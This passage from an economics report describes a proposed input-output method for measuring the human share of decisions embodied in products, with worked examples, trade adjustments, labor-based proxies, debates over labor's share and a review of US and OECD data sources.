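People made 5 of the 8 weighted decisions embodied in a dollar of groceries, so S is 62.5 percent, even though people make 90 percent of the grocers' own decisions. The same calculation gives 40 percent for logistics and 20 percent for digital services.

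Almost all of this method comes from carbon footprinting. *Consumption-based accounts for the UK, 1990 to 2023* (Owen, 2026), which sets out the method behind the UK's official figures, divides each industry's emissions by its output to get a list e, then calculates the footprint as F = e′Ly, where e′ is e written as a row. The OECD's *Greenhouse gas footprint indicators* combine emissions by industry in the same way with tables that link many countries. Replacing emissions with decisions gives the total number of decisions behind any set of purchases, and replacing them with human decisions gives the number made by humans. The only new step is to divide the human footprint by the total. The closest equivalent in energy would be the renewable share of all the energy that went into a product.

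This division is also useful because automation may greatly increase the number of decisions. Software can reprice a product every hour, for example, when a manager used to do it every month. S would then fall, even though a footprint of human decisions alone could hold steady.

### Looking back one layer at a time

Each term of the series can also be analyzed separately as a production layer, one step further back in the supply chain than the term before it. Replacing L with Aⁿ in the formula gives the human share n steps behind the seller.

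| Production layer | Weighted decisions | Of which human | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grocer | 4 | 3.6 | 90% |
| Direct suppliers | 3 | 1.2 | 40% |
| Suppliers' suppliers | 1 | 0.2 | 20% |

Digital services appear in two of the layers because grocers buy them directly and also pay for them through the price of freight. A grocer who surveyed only direct suppliers would miss the second purchase and get 4.8 / 7, or 69 percent.

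Now suppose that people stop making decisions in digital services and make only 10 percent of the decisions in logistics. The grocers change nothing, so their own human share stays at 90 percent, but the share drops from 40 to 7 percent among their direct suppliers and from 20 percent to zero among their suppliers' suppliers. S falls from 62.5 to 47.5 percent.

A change in an industry's human share affects S in proportion to the number of decisions that industry makes. Digital services account for 2 of the 8 decisions behind groceries, so every 10-point fall in that industry's human share lowers S by 2.5 points. The same fall in logistics also lowers S by 2.5 points, while in the grocers' own share it lowers S by 5. As long as grocers make half of the decisions and people make 90 percent of those, S cannot fall below 45 percent, even if machines make every decision at the grocers' suppliers.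 A national statistic for groceries could therefore look reassuring when hardly any human judgment remained among the suppliers, which is a good reason to publish the layers as well as the total.

The human share will not always fall with distance from the customer. In the simulated supply chain described earlier, it would probably rise.

### Why the total for a closed economy does not change

Tracing decisions through supply chains moves them from the industries where they were made to the products they served. In an economy with no foreign trade, the total stays the same, so tracing can't uncover machine decisions that an ordinary count missed.

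Suppose final buyers spend $100 on digital services, $100 on logistics and $800 on groceries. Multiplying by L gives the output of each industry:

- Digital services: 100 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 800 = $280
- Logistics: 100 + 0.5 × 800 = $500
- Groceries: $800

The decisions can then be added up by the industry that made them or by the product that final buyers bought.

| | Decisions by industry | Of which human | Decisions by final product | Of which human |
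|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital services | 2,800 | 560 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Logistics | 2,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 240 |
| Groceries | 3,200 | 2,880 | 6,400 | 4,000 |
| Total | 8,000 | 4,440 | 8,000 | 4,440 |

Either way, people made 4,440 of the 8,000 decisions, or 55.5 percent. This is not an accident of the numbers. The human decisions behind all final purchases are

Σ_k y_k Σ_j h_j w_j L_jk

The order of addition makes no difference, so the same sum is

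Σ_j h_j w_j Σ_k L_jk y_k

The second part, Σ_k L_jk y_k, is x_j, the output of industry j. The expression therefore reduces to Σ_j h_j w_j x_j, which adds up the human decisions in every industry directly, without L. The same steps without h show that the totals for all decisions also match, so the ratio does too.

The table adds a breakdown of the decisions by final product. Groceries account for 40 percent of the decisions when counted by industry but 80 percent when counted by final product, because most digital services and logistics are used to supply groceries. The table can also compare buyers. A household that spends all its money on groceries depends on decisions that are 62.5 percent human. If it moves half its spending to digital services, the figure drops to 39 percent.

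The identity also helps catch two mistakes. The first is weighting the three values of S by what buyers spend on each product instead of by the number of decisions behind it. This gives 56.0 percent, which is slightly too high because a dollar of digital services has more decisions behind it than a dollar of groceries. The second mistake is worse: multiplying the decisions embodied in a dollar of each product by its industry's whole output instead of by final purchases only. This counts the logistics behind groceries once as logistics and again as groceries, which raises the total from 8,000 decisions to 12,200 and lowers the human share to 47 percent.

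### Imports

Once goods and services cross a border, the total is no longer the same, and a country has two human shares. The production-based share covers decisions made by the country's own businesses, including those behind exports. The consumption-based share covers decisions behind the final goods and services its residents buy, wherever people or machines made those decisions.

We can split the invented economy into two countries. Northland has all the logistics and groceries, and Southland has all the digital services. Northland's residents buy $720 of groceries. Southland's residents buy $80 of groceries, $100 of logistics and $100 of digital services. Each country exports $180 to the other, so trade balances, and the world's output is the same as before.

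| | Production-based share | Consumption-based share |
|---|---|---|
| Northland | 3,880 / 5,200 = 74.6% | 3,600 / 5,760 = 62.5% |
| Southland | 560 / 2,800 = 20.0% | 840 / 2,240 = 37.5% |
| World | 4,440 / 8,000 = 55.5% | 4,440 / 8,000 = 55.5% |

People still make most decisions in Northland's own businesses, but its shoppers rely on Southland's software every time they buy food. If people stopped making any decisions in Southland, Northland's production-based share would stay at 74.6 percent, while its consumption-based share would fall to 57.5 percent.

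*A synthesis of carbon in international trade* (Peters, Davis and Andrew, 2012) defines the emissions from a country's consumption as those from its production, minus exports, plus imports. A statistician can convert a count of decisions from production to consumption in the same way. Northland's businesses make 5,200 decisions, including 880 for Southland's shoppers, and Southland makes 1,440 for Northland's shoppers. Northland's consumption therefore involves 5,200 − 880 + 1,440 = 5,760 decisions. The same calculation for human decisions gives 3,880 − 568 + 288 = 3,600. The statistician has to adjust both counts for trade before calculating the human share, because percentages of different totals can't be added or subtracted.

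For the world as a whole, exports and imports cancel out, so the two shares must be equal. T20 Brasil, a group of think tanks that advised Brazil's G20 presidency, makes the same point about emissions, whose production and consumption totals should match globally but differ significantly between countries.

According to the UK's Office for National Statistics (2026), British residents and businesses emitted 480 million tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2023, measured as carbon dioxide equivalent, while the country's consumption caused 699 million tonnes, 46 percent more. Owen reports that the production figure fell by 43 percent between 1990 and 2023, but the consumption figure fell by only 24 percent. Emissions within the UK's borders fell by 53 percent, and the statistics office suggests that this may be because the economy moved from manufacturing to services and came to depend more on imports.

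Automated decisions could move abroad in a similar way. If a government required human approval for freight pricing, its companies might buy the same service from a country without that rule. The production-based share would rise because fewer automated decisions would remain at home, and officials might take that for success. But the consumption-based share would not rise, because shoppers would depend on automated decisions as much as before.

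Calculating it requires a table that lists each industry separately for every country or region, so that British logistics and Chinese logistics each have their own w and h. Owen's table covers 11 regions. Wood (2017) explains in *Environmental footprints* that before such tables were common, analysts often assumed that foreign producers used the same technology as domestic ones. Making that assumption about decisions could defeat the purpose of the calculation. If Northland had no data on Southland and applied Northland's average human share to the imported software, it would report a consumption-based share of 76 percent instead of the true 62.5 percent.

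Statisticians would also have to assign each decision to a country. If a British airline's software buys fuel in Singapore, the purchase counts as British under the residence principle, which the national accounts use, and as Singaporean if purchases are assigned by location. The residence principle is better here because the input-output tables already follow it. Under this principle, the location of the software's data center also makes no difference.

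### What the calculation assumes

The formula holds exactly only under conditions that no real economy meets.

The calculation assumes fixed proportions, meaning that each industry always uses the same inputs, and makes the same number of weighted decisions, per dollar of output. This is reasonable for describing a past year but much less so for a forecast. Wood notes that researchers have used footprints almost exclusively to describe past years, using the technology and trade of the year in question.

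The fall from 62.5 to 47.5 percent, for instance, came from changing only h. But a logistics industry that had replaced most of its dispatchers would probably buy more software. If it spent 30 cents per dollar on digital services rather than 20, the embodied human share of groceries would be 44.7 percent. *Structural economic change under the digital transformation* (2026) uses a model without fixed proportions, in which businesses can substitute digital inputs for capital and labor. Easier substitution or larger jumps in productivity can cause bigger adjustments across the production network. The paper also points out that a table shows how much an industry spends on digital inputs but less about how those inputs interact with its workers, so an analyst can't read the right substitution rate directly from the data.

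The assumption of fixed proportions holds better when decisions are weighted by the money at stake than when they are simply counted. A manager who sets one price for a million boxes makes no more decisions than one who sets it for a thousand, but the money at stake grows roughly in line with sales.

**The method assumes that each industry makes one average product.** Kitzes calls this homogeneity and considers it perhaps the method's most important assumption. Suppose people make 60 percent of the decisions in carrying food to grocers but only 10 percent in delivering parcels to households. Since grocers buy four-fifths of logistics output, the industry average is still 50 percent, and the formula still gives 62.5 percent for groceries and 40 percent for household deliveries. The true figures would be 65 and 13 percent.

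The logistics average mostly reflects the industry's biggest customer, groceries, so the error is small for groceries and very large for parcels. The national total is still correct at 55.5 percent because the overstatement for parcels exactly offsets the understatement for groceries. Splitting logistics into two industries would fix the problem, but only with separate data on h for each.

The formula allocates an industry's decisions among its customers in proportion to what each one pays. If a large supermarket negotiates to pay half what a corner shop pays for the same delivery, the formula assigns it half as many decisions, even though the dispatcher or the software did the same work for both.

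This matters when businesses outsource. Suppose grocers pass the machine-made tenth of their decisions to a digital services company, which from then on buys the stock itself and resells it to them for a margin too small to affect the table. (If the grocers only rented the software, the orders would still commit their money and stay in their figures.) The grocers' human share rises from 90 to 100 percent, although no person makes an additional decision. The embodied share rises only from 62.5 to 63.9 percent. It rises because the formula spreads the digital services company's new decisions over everyone who buys digital services, so some of the grocers' machine-made orders are attributed to people who bought something else. The embodied share is still much more accurate than a survey of the shop would be, which may be the best argument for using it to guard against companies that want to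 appear to rely on human judgment more than they do.

Price can also be a poor guide to importance. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the industry's supply chain, argues that when one supplier controls an input that is hard to replace, a single decision by that supplier can affect everything downstream. A freight-pricing model might cost grocers a tenth of a cent per dollar of sales and still determine which towns get fresh food. The formula would give the model's supplier about as much weight as a supplier of printer paper, unless its w was high enough to offset the low price. Weighting by money at stake helps if the statistician counts what the decision puts at risk for others as well as what the software company earns.

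### Whether anyone can use up judgment

Energy seems well suited to this kind of accounting because production consumes it. Once the jam factory has burned its gas, nobody else can burn it. Delivering groceries doesn't use up a dispatcher's judgment in the same way. The route plan still exists after the truck has arrived, the dispatcher can make another one tomorrow, and the same plan may serve a hundred customers. So someone could fairly ask what it means for a dollar of groceries to embody five human decisions.

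Like a human decision, the carbon dioxide emitted in making a product doesn't travel with it. Wood writes that an embodied impact is "not a tangible quantity" but a way of allocating responsibility for something tangible, such as an emission, to the products of the process that caused it. Peters and colleagues measure physical and embodied carbon separately. In 2004, international trade moved 149 million tonnes of carbon physically inside harvested wood products. Another 1,661 million tonnes was "embodied" in traded goods and services, meaning that producers had already released it into the air while making them. In the paper's example, a furniture factory may turn timber into a table or use it as office paper. Only the timber in the table reaches the customer's home, but the accounts assign both uses to whoever buys the table.

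Calling decisions "embodied" means attributing them to the purchase they served. Nothing has to travel along the supply chain or be used up.

Economists have already traced something else that production doesn't use up. A company that builds on a research result leaves the result available to everyone else. *Embodied technology diffusion*, an OECD study of ten countries, nevertheless follows research and development (R&D) through the economy by treating purchases of components and machinery as carriers of technology. It found that the five industries that did the most R&D accounted for 60 to 80 percent of the total, while the five that used the most technology accounted in most countries for only 40 to 50 percent. Service industries were the main buyers of sophisticated equipment that manufacturers had developed. Fusillo and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to 23 industries in 30 countries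 and found that embodied R&D spreads very widely, but through lopsided links. Neither result would have shown up in a list of who spends what on research. (Machinery needs special treatment, because standard tables record it as investment and not as an intermediate input.)

The R&D studies show that economists can do this for an intangible input, but they don't settle whether it makes sense to attribute decisions to buyers. The usual justification for attributing carbon emissions to buyers is that their demand prompted the production that caused the emissions. That reasoning works well for decisions someone makes separately for each load, such as when to send a truck, but less well for decisions that cover the whole business. A logistics firm chooses its pricing software once, and would choose the same software if one household bought fewer strawberries. S is therefore best understood as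 an average over everything an industry sold, not as the number of decisions that would disappear if one shopper bought nothing.

The formula handles refusals even less well. When a bank's software turns down a loan, the money at stake counts toward the bank's w, and the formula then assigns the decision to people who did buy something from the bank. It assigns none of the decision to the rejected applicant, who bought nothing but was affected most. Adjusting the table can't fix this, because an input-output table records only sales that took place. This is another reason to count decisions about individuals separately.

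Decisions also differ from fuel in that later decisions can cancel earlier ones, and earlier ones can leave later ones with little to decide. A grocer who sends back a bad delivery overrules the software that dispatched it, but can't recover the diesel the truck burned. S adds decisions together without accounting for these effects. A human grocer who rejected half of what an automated supplier sent would have much more control than S implies. A grocer who could choose only between two automated suppliers using the same model would have less.

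Peters and colleagues call allocation schemes "a human construct" and note that different ones may serve different purposes. Assigning decisions to the final buyer is a sensible way to find out whose judgment a household or country relies on. It would be poorly suited to finding out who could have changed the outcome, because that depends on the order of the decisions and who had the power to reverse them.

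## Making a first estimate from labor and occupation data

Until someone measures the human share of each industry's decisions, an analyst could use human work as a stand-in in the calculation. Statistical agencies already publish how many people work in each industry, what jobs they do and what they earn. Economists have traced work through input-output tables since the 1950s, so the method is well tested. It is harder to know how much an analyst can infer about judgment from an estimate of work.

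### Seventy years of tracing work

The labor content of a product is all the human work that went into making it, including the work of suppliers, measured in hours or wages. In 1953, Leontief calculated it for American trade. According to the theory of the time, a country with as much machinery as the United States should have exported goods that took a lot of capital to make and imported goods that took a lot of labor.

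Leontief took the 1947 input-output table, which had 200 industries, and recorded the labor and capital that each industry used per unit of output. Multiplying these by the Leontief inverse added the labor and capital of suppliers, as Schluter and Lee explain in *Is Leontief's Paradox Applicable to U.S. Agricultural Trade?* He then worked out what lay behind $1 million of exports and $1 million of imports. Macmillan's *Testing the Heckscher-Ohlin Model*, a textbook chapter, gives the results:

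| | Labor | Capital | Capital per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million of US exports | 182 person-years | $2.55 million | $14,000 |
| $1 million of US imports | 170 person-years | $3.1 million | $18,200 |

Leontief found that U.S. exports contained more labor and less capital than U.S. imports, the opposite of what he expected. One explanation for this "paradox", which economists still debate, is that he counted all workers alike, so a year of an engineer's time had the same weight as a year of a farmhand's. Anyone using labor data to estimate human judgment would first have to weight different kinds of work differently.

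Leontief also had no data on foreign factories, so he assumed they worked like American ones. This was defensible because the theory he was testing made the same assumption. A similar assumption about decisions would be much harder to defend, as Northland's imported software showed.

People who accept the totals can still disagree about what they mean. Leamer objected in 1980 that Leontief should have compared the content of net exports with that of domestic consumption, a comparison that makes the paradox disappear for 1947. Duchin (2000) questions this in *International Trade*, partly because Leamer had to assume that all countries share the same technology and tastes, and partly because Leamer conceded that the paradox held in other years.

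In 1973 the Italian economist Luigi Pasinetti gave this kind of calculation a more general form. He treated all the work behind a product as if one "vertically integrated" industry had done it, from raw materials to the finished product. If l is a row listing the labor used per dollar of output in each industry, the labor content of every product is

v = l(I − A)⁻¹

Suppose that in the invented economy of the last section, digital services and logistics firms pay their workers 50 cents per dollar of output, and grocers pay 30 cents. A dollar of groceries requires $0.20 of digital services, $0.50 of logistics and $1.00 of grocers' output, so its labor content is 0.2 × 50 + 0.5 × 50 + 30 = 65 cents. The other 35 cents go to owners and the government.

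Tables that cover many countries extend this to the work behind imports. *The Employment Footprints of Nations* (Alsamawi, Murray and Lenzen, 2014) calculates how many workers at home and abroad support each country's consumption. *Analysing Effects of International Trade on Global Income and Employment*, by the same authors, describes a country whose footprint exceeds its own workforce as a net importer of work. They call such countries "masters" and the net exporters "servants". Hong Kong, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Switzerland ranked highest among the masters in 2010, and many African and Asian countries were servants. According to the OECD's *Trade in employment* database, foreign customers sustained 30 to 60 percent of business jobs in most European countries in 2020, and more than 11 million jobs in the United States.

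Work can be a misleading measure of control. A servant may do most of the work while the master decides what gets done, and a country can do much of the world's work while having little say in what the world makes.

Marcel Timmer, Sébastien Miroudot and Gaaitzen de Vries came closer to separating the two in *Functional specialisation in trade* (2019). They divided the labor income in each country's exports by whether workers did management, research and development (R&D), marketing, or fabrication (physically making things). A carmaker's designers count under R&D and its welders under fabrication, although both work in the same industry. They then compared each country's shares with the world average. If management earned 20 percent of the labor income in one country's exports and 10 percent worldwide, that country would score 2 for management.

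### Scoring occupations for decision-making

A first estimate of human judgment could use the same approach but sort jobs by how much decision-making they involve. The data and the method exist, but combining them this way is a proposal.

1. Take a table of employment and pay by industry and occupation. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes one.
2. Give each occupation a score s from 0 to 1 for decision-making. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, includes ratings for how important it is to make decisions and solve problems in a job, and for how much freedom workers have to decide without a supervisor.
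3. Multiply each occupation's pay by its score, add up the results for each industry, and divide by the industry's output. This gives decision-weighted pay per dollar of output.
4. Multiply by the Leontief inverse to include suppliers.
5. Divide by the product's total labor content to get the fraction of the paid work behind it that involves deciding.

In symbols, the decision-weighted pay in a dollar of product k is

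J_k = Σ_j Σ_o s_o p_oj L_jk

where p_oj is what industry j pays occupation o per dollar of output.

To keep the example small, we can use only two occupation groups. "Planners" (managers, buyers and engineers) have a score of 0.8. Everyone else, including drivers, warehouse workers and shop staff, has a score of 0.2.

| Industry | Planners' pay per dollar of output | Other workers' pay | Decision-weighted pay |
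|---|---|---|---|
| Digital services | 40¢ | 10¢ | 34¢ |
| Logistics | 10¢ | 40¢ | 16¢ |
| Groceries | 10¢ | 20¢ | 12¢ |

A dollar of groceries therefore contains 0.2 × 34 + 0.5 × 16 + 12 = 26.8 cents of decision-weighted pay, or 41 percent of the 65 cents of labor.

If planners earn $60 an hour and other workers $20, the same groceries score only 29 percent when measured by hours instead of pay, because planners account for a smaller share of the time than of the pay. Pay is the better measure if high wages reflect responsibility for bigger decisions, but hours are better if high wages mostly reflect scarce qualifications. Both are true to some degree, so an analyst should probably publish both estimates.

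We can compare the results with the embodied human shares from the last section, which came from (equally invented) data on decisions.

| Product | Estimate from pay | Embodied human share of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Digital services | 68% | 20% |
| Logistics | 38% | 40% |
| Groceries | 41% | 62.5% |

The levels in the two columns need not match, because one shows the share of paid work that involves deciding and the other shows the share of decisions that people made. The difference in order is more worrying, since digital services come first in the estimate from pay and last in the decision data. Their engineers are well paid and use plenty of judgment, but they use it to build software that then makes most of the industry's decisions. Counting their pay therefore reintroduces the developers' influence into the estimate.

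It would also miss most of the change we want to detect. If the firms kept the same staff on the same pay, the labor estimate would stay at 41 percent even after automation cut the embodied human share of groceries from 62.5 to 47.5 percent.

The same AI exposure score can go with less control for workers in one occupation and more in another. *AI Worker Management technologies in traditional industries* (Collodoro, Fanti and colleagues, 2026) used O*NET to find out which jobs are most exposed to AI that manages workers. It searched patents from 1975 to 2022 for descriptions of what such systems do, then measured how closely those descriptions matched the tasks in each occupation. Production workers and engineers were among the most exposed groups. The paper suggests that exposure probably means taking more orders from software for production workers, while for engineers it may mean designing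 the software.

O*NET also gives each occupation one score for the whole economy, so a buyer who negotiates every contract would count the same as one who clicks through an AI's recommendations. Because its updates take years to cover every occupation, some scores will describe jobs as they were before AI agents were in use.

That delay could help analysts construct a baseline. In 2015, for example, people still made many of the decisions that AI agents make now, so decision-weighted pay would have been a fair guide to where in a supply chain decisions were made. An analyst could use the 2015 figures as a rough stand-in for w, the weighted decisions per dollar of output, and get h from another source. This would weight decisions by what they cost to make, which has its drawbacks, but it might be good enough to show which industries to study first.

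The input-output table need not be completely up to date. Schluter and Lee cite research on the US food system that found changes in what industries bought from each other explained much less of the change in labor needs than changes in each industry's own use of labor did. Annual employment data combined with a table from a few years earlier might therefore be accurate enough, at least while supply chains change slowly.

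### Labor's share today

Tracing doesn't change the total in a closed economy, so the labor content of everything final buyers purchase equals workers' total pay. In the invented economy, that is $630 of the $1,000 final buyers spend, or 63 percent, which is also labor's share of income.

In the United States, labor's share of output in the nonfarm business sector was 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is the lowest since the series began in 1947. For the whole economy, Commerce Department data show pay and benefits at 49.6 percent of gross domestic income. At that rate, 2026 would be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half, as Main Street Independent reports in *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

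These records may partly reflect tariffs rather than AI. Joel Prakken points out in Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) that the Bureau of Labor Statistics does not subtract taxes on production and imports from output. Customs duties go to neither workers nor owners, so when they surge, labor's share falls even if employers treat their workers as before. After removing those taxes, Prakken finds no decline in labor's share between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the first quarter of 2026. The adjusted series ends two quarters before the latest official figure, so it does not rule out a more recent effect from AI.

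Prakken expects a falling labor share to be the surest sign that firms are adopting AI agents. A falling share could well indicate that agents are replacing workers, but the share would hardly change if agents took over only the workers' decisions.

### Whether labor content could fall to zero

*You are not a horse* (Albrecht, 2026) uses labor content to examine a popular prediction that AI will do to workers what tractors did to horses. Taken literally, the prediction means that no spending would pay for human work at any point in the supply chain. A restaurant meal would need no cook, waiter, farmer or driver, and nobody to build the truck.

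Albrecht doubts that this will happen, because people will spend the money they save on automated products on something else. As manufactured goods became cheaper over the past century, Americans spent more of their income on services, which pay a larger share of their revenue to workers. Workers also receive a larger share of value added in industries that buy a lot of software (67 percent) than in industries that buy little (55 percent).

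Even a very pessimistic scenario leaves something for labor. Albrecht supposes that AI takes over 85 percent of the economy, including software, accounting, law, logistics and most management. The remaining 15 percent of spending goes to things such as elder care, skilled trades and live performance, in which at least 30 percent of the price pays for human work. Labor's share of all spending is then at least

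0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045, or 4.5 percent.

This estimate is a lower bound because it counts no labor in the other 85 percent of spending. The bound is only as reliable as the two numbers multiplied to get it. If human services kept 5 percent of spending instead of 15, the bound would be 1.5 percent.

Albrecht takes seriously an argument that those numbers won't hold, which Philip Trammell sets out in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Trammell starts with a case in which human work does very well. Let K be the quantity of machine-made goods a person consumes and L the quantity of human services, and suppose that the person's satisfaction is

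u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services only 1. But machines can keep making more goods, while the number of human workers is limited. Eventually doubling K again adds almost no satisfaction, people would rather have a concert ticket than a second warehouse of clothes, and labor's share of spending rises toward 100 percent.

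Trammell thinks the real world will probably be different, for several reasons.

**Human services take time.** An hour at a concert is an hour away from everything else, and machines may provide something much better to do with it. If L is now the fraction of a person's time spent on human services and N is the quality of the machine-made alternatives, satisfaction could be

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^(−K)) + L

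When N(1 − e^(−K)) > 1, every hour of a human service makes the person worse off, so the best choice is L = 0 even if the service is free. Similarly, many people who prefer a self-driving Waymo would not take an Uber with a human driver at any price.

**New products compete with old ones.** Original Coca-Cola had more than half of the US soda market in 1940 and has less than a fifth today. It tastes much the same, but companies kept inventing other drinks. AI could invent alternatives to human services much faster.

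**Other things are scarce too.** Natural beaches, minerals and patented products may also stay scarce and absorb the money people save. Contests such as lawsuits, marketing and war may absorb it too, because each side wants more than its rival however much it already has. Very rich people may compete over who owns the most productive capital instead of who employs the most musicians.

Albrecht and Trammell also read history differently. Albrecht cites research that attributes more than three-quarters of the historical shift between agriculture, manufacturing and services to rising incomes rather than changing prices. Imas similarly argues in *What will be scarce?* that richer people want relationships, status and exclusivity as well as commodities, and that this demand will bring back jobs. Trammell replies with Hubmer's 2023 study of 362 kinds of goods, which found that richer Americans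 do spend more of their budgets on products with labor-intensive supply chains, as Albrecht's argument requires. Labor's share still fell, because new technology kept making capital more useful.

The 15 percent figure seems reasonable as long as machines are bad at nursing, plumbing and surgery. Once they are good at these jobs, the figure depends on whether people will pay for a human worker because the worker is human. Today's spending is weak evidence that they will, since most patients choose a human surgeon only because no robot can do the whole job. Arts, entertainment and recreation, where it matters most that a human does the work, account for only 1.1 percent of US GDP, and wages in that sector account for less than 0.6 percent.

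Even if Albrecht is right, a labor share of 4.5 percent might not be enough to preserve workers' influence. Trammell writes that a share that settled below 5 percent would concentrate influence about as much as one that fell to zero. Total pay would still match today's if output grew about twelvefold, and Trammell thinks wages could well rise. But workers would depend on an economy in which other people, or machines, controlled nearly all the income.

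Albrecht's bound also doesn't set a minimum for human judgment. A care worker's wages might make up 30 percent of the price of elder care even if software decides which patients the worker visits, for how long and in what order.

### Work without judgment

Wages depend on effort, skill and scarcity as well as judgment. If a shortage of drivers and warehouse staff raised their pay by a fifth, the decision-weighted pay in a dollar of logistics would rise from 16 to 17.6 cents, although nobody would have made an extra decision. Counting hours avoids this problem, but the hours needed for a unit of output fall as productivity rises. US output per hour in nonfarm business has grown by an average of 2.2 percent a year since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so the labor content of a unit of output has dropped by about four-fifths. People's control over the economy clearly didn't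 fall by that much, so the estimate should be a fraction of all the labor in a product, not a number of hours.

Owners cause the opposite error, an underestimate, because they can make decisions without earning wages. A founder who chooses every supplier but lives on dividends adds nothing to a measure based on pay. In the future Trammell describes, a few owners might receive almost all income and personally decide where it goes. The labor estimate would then be close to zero even though humans still made the largest decisions, and the real problem would be that so few people made them.

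Workers can also earn wages without deciding much, and this error is likely to grow as AI spreads. Collodoro and colleagues describe AI systems that collect data on workers, often in real time, and use it to assign tasks and shifts, monitor performance or predict how well people will work. Their review of earlier studies singles out warehouses that use "chaotic storage", in which goods go wherever there is space and only the software keeps track of them. Workers there can't find anything without instructions and, according to one study, have lost all their autonomy. But the review also cites research showing that in traditional workplaces these systems mostly support managers' decisions instead of replacing them.

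Labor content can rise while human judgment falls. For example, a hypothetical warehouse company spends 10 cents of every dollar of sales on supervisors, who decide where to put stock and who fetches it, and 40 cents on pickers, who choose their own routes. The company then installs software that makes all of these decisions. Spending on supervisors falls to 4 cents, while spending on pickers rises to 50 cents because the company hires more of them to offer faster delivery. Labor content rises from 50 to 54 cents per dollar of sales, although people now decide almost nothing about how the warehouse runs.

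With the scores used earlier, decision-weighted pay falls only from 16 to 13.2 cents. This drop is far too small because the pickers still have their occupation's national score of 0.2. With a more realistic score of zero for them, decision-weighted pay would fall to 3.2 cents.

If the company kept all its supervisors to watch the screens, decision-weighted pay would rise to 18 cents. The payroll would show more managers and workers for each dollar of sales than before. Someone would have to ask the supervisors what they still decide, or look at the system's logs, to find out that the software had taken over the decisions.

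## Finding production data that show AI as an input

The warehouse company's payroll did not show that software had taken over its decisions, but its purchases might, since the company had to get the software from somewhere. Input-output tables record what businesses buy.

The formula for the embodied human share needs only A, w and h, not a separate figure for AI. But in real tables, a company whose AI sets freight prices can be in the same row as a firm of human programmers, and one average h would be wrong for both. Data on AI spending would let a statistician split that row. They would also provide a check, because if an industry doubles its AI spending and reports the same human share as before, it may not be measuring that share properly.

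### The tables a builder could use

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles GDP, publishes free supply and use tables. The supply table lists the products each industry makes, and the use table lists the products each industry buys. Together they yield A. The tables come in versions with 15, 71 and 402 industries, and BEA publishes separate import tables for the 71- and 402-industry versions.

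BEA updates the annual tables every September. The September 2025 update extended the industry accounts to 2024, a delay of about nine months. But BEA produces the 402-industry version only for "benchmark" years, using the economic census that the Census Bureau conducts every five years (BEA 2018). The 2012 benchmark came out in November 2018, and the 2017 benchmark came out with a revision in 2023. At that pace, the 2022 tables would arrive around 2028, and the 2027 tables, probably the first to cover a year of widespread AI agents, around 2033. In the meantime, BEA produces the annual tables by updating the last benchmark with less complete data.

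For imports, a builder would need a table that links countries. *Development of OECD Inter-Country Input-Output Database and related indicators, 2025 edition* (Yamano, Webb and colleagues, 2026) describes one that covers 50 industries in 80 economies, plus the rest of the world, from 1995 to 2022. The OECD (2025) launched it in November 2025, when its newest data were already almost three years old. The industries are also broad. One includes supermarkets, wholesalers and car repair shops, and another includes software publishers, newspapers, film studios and television.

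Some of the OECD's cells are based on little evidence. The database's latest national table for China was for 2020, and it had no 2022 table for the United States. It had no national table for any year for Myanmar, the United Arab Emirates or the Democratic Republic of the Congo, so the OECD had to estimate what industries in those countries buy from each other.

Other international tables give up country detail for industry detail, or the reverse. The IIOA, an association of input-output researchers, lists EXIOBASE, with 163 industries but only 43 countries and five regions, and EMERGING, with 245 economies and 135 sectors up to 2022. According to release notes on the software site R-universe (2026), the EU's FIGARO tables reach 2023 and the Asian Development Bank's reach 2023 or 2024.

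None of these tables can distinguish a grocer that uses an AI-run freight broker from one that phones a dispatcher, but data on transactions between individual firms could. A few countries hold such data, mostly from value-added tax records. *Synthetic supply networks* (Ng, Mungo and colleagues, 2026) describes these data as highly confidential and hardly usable by most researchers.

Their substitute is an artificial network built from public statistics. The program gives each invented firm a realistic number of suppliers and customers, links the firms, assigns a value to each link, and then adjusts the values until they add up to a real input-output table. A version for Hungary in 2015 has 100,000 firms and 3.8 million links. It could help test how much industry averages hide, but because its firms are invented, it can't show which real firms rely on AI.

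| Source | Industries | Coverage | Delay | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US annual tables | 71 | United States | About 9 months | Free |
| US benchmark tables | 402 | United States | About 6 years | Free |
| OECD tables | 50 | 80 economies and the rest of the world | About 3 years | Free |
| Firm-level transactions | Individual firms | A few countries | Varies | Confidential |

The best starting point for an American series is probably the 71-industry annual table, with the OECD table for imports.

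National accountants count a shop's output as its markup, not its sales. If a $4 box of strawberries brings the farm $2.20, freight and wholesale firms $0.60 and the grocer $1.20, the household appears to buy from all three industries, and the grocer's output is only $1.20. Calculating the human share for one box therefore means combining three purchases. The grocer's w also has to be per dollar of markup. The grocer commits $2.80 to stock the box, so its w is 2.80 / 1.20, or 2.3. Tax records include whole invoices instead, which is one reason firm-level data and input-output tables don't match exactly.

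### Five ways to acquire the same AI

BEA's tables track thousands of products, including three kinds of powered circular saw blade for woodworking. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*, by BEA economists Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), confirms that none of these products is solely AI. When a grocer starts using an AI ordering system, what the accounts show depends on how the grocer gets it.

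If the grocer pays a monthly subscription, accountants record the fee as an intermediate input, and it enters A in the same cell as the grocer's payroll software. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025) gives the example of a software developer who pays $25 to use an AI code generator for three months and sells the resulting program for $100. The accounts show a $25 purchase and $75 of value added by the developer, which includes any productivity gain from the AI.

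If the grocer buys the system outright, accountants record an investment, which belongs to final demand and never enters A. The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts' *DZ.7 Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts* would extend the rules for software to AI. Under those rules, a license is also an asset if the buyer expects to use it for more than a year and takes on the risks and rewards of ownership, so a grocer could remove its AI from A by signing a different contract.

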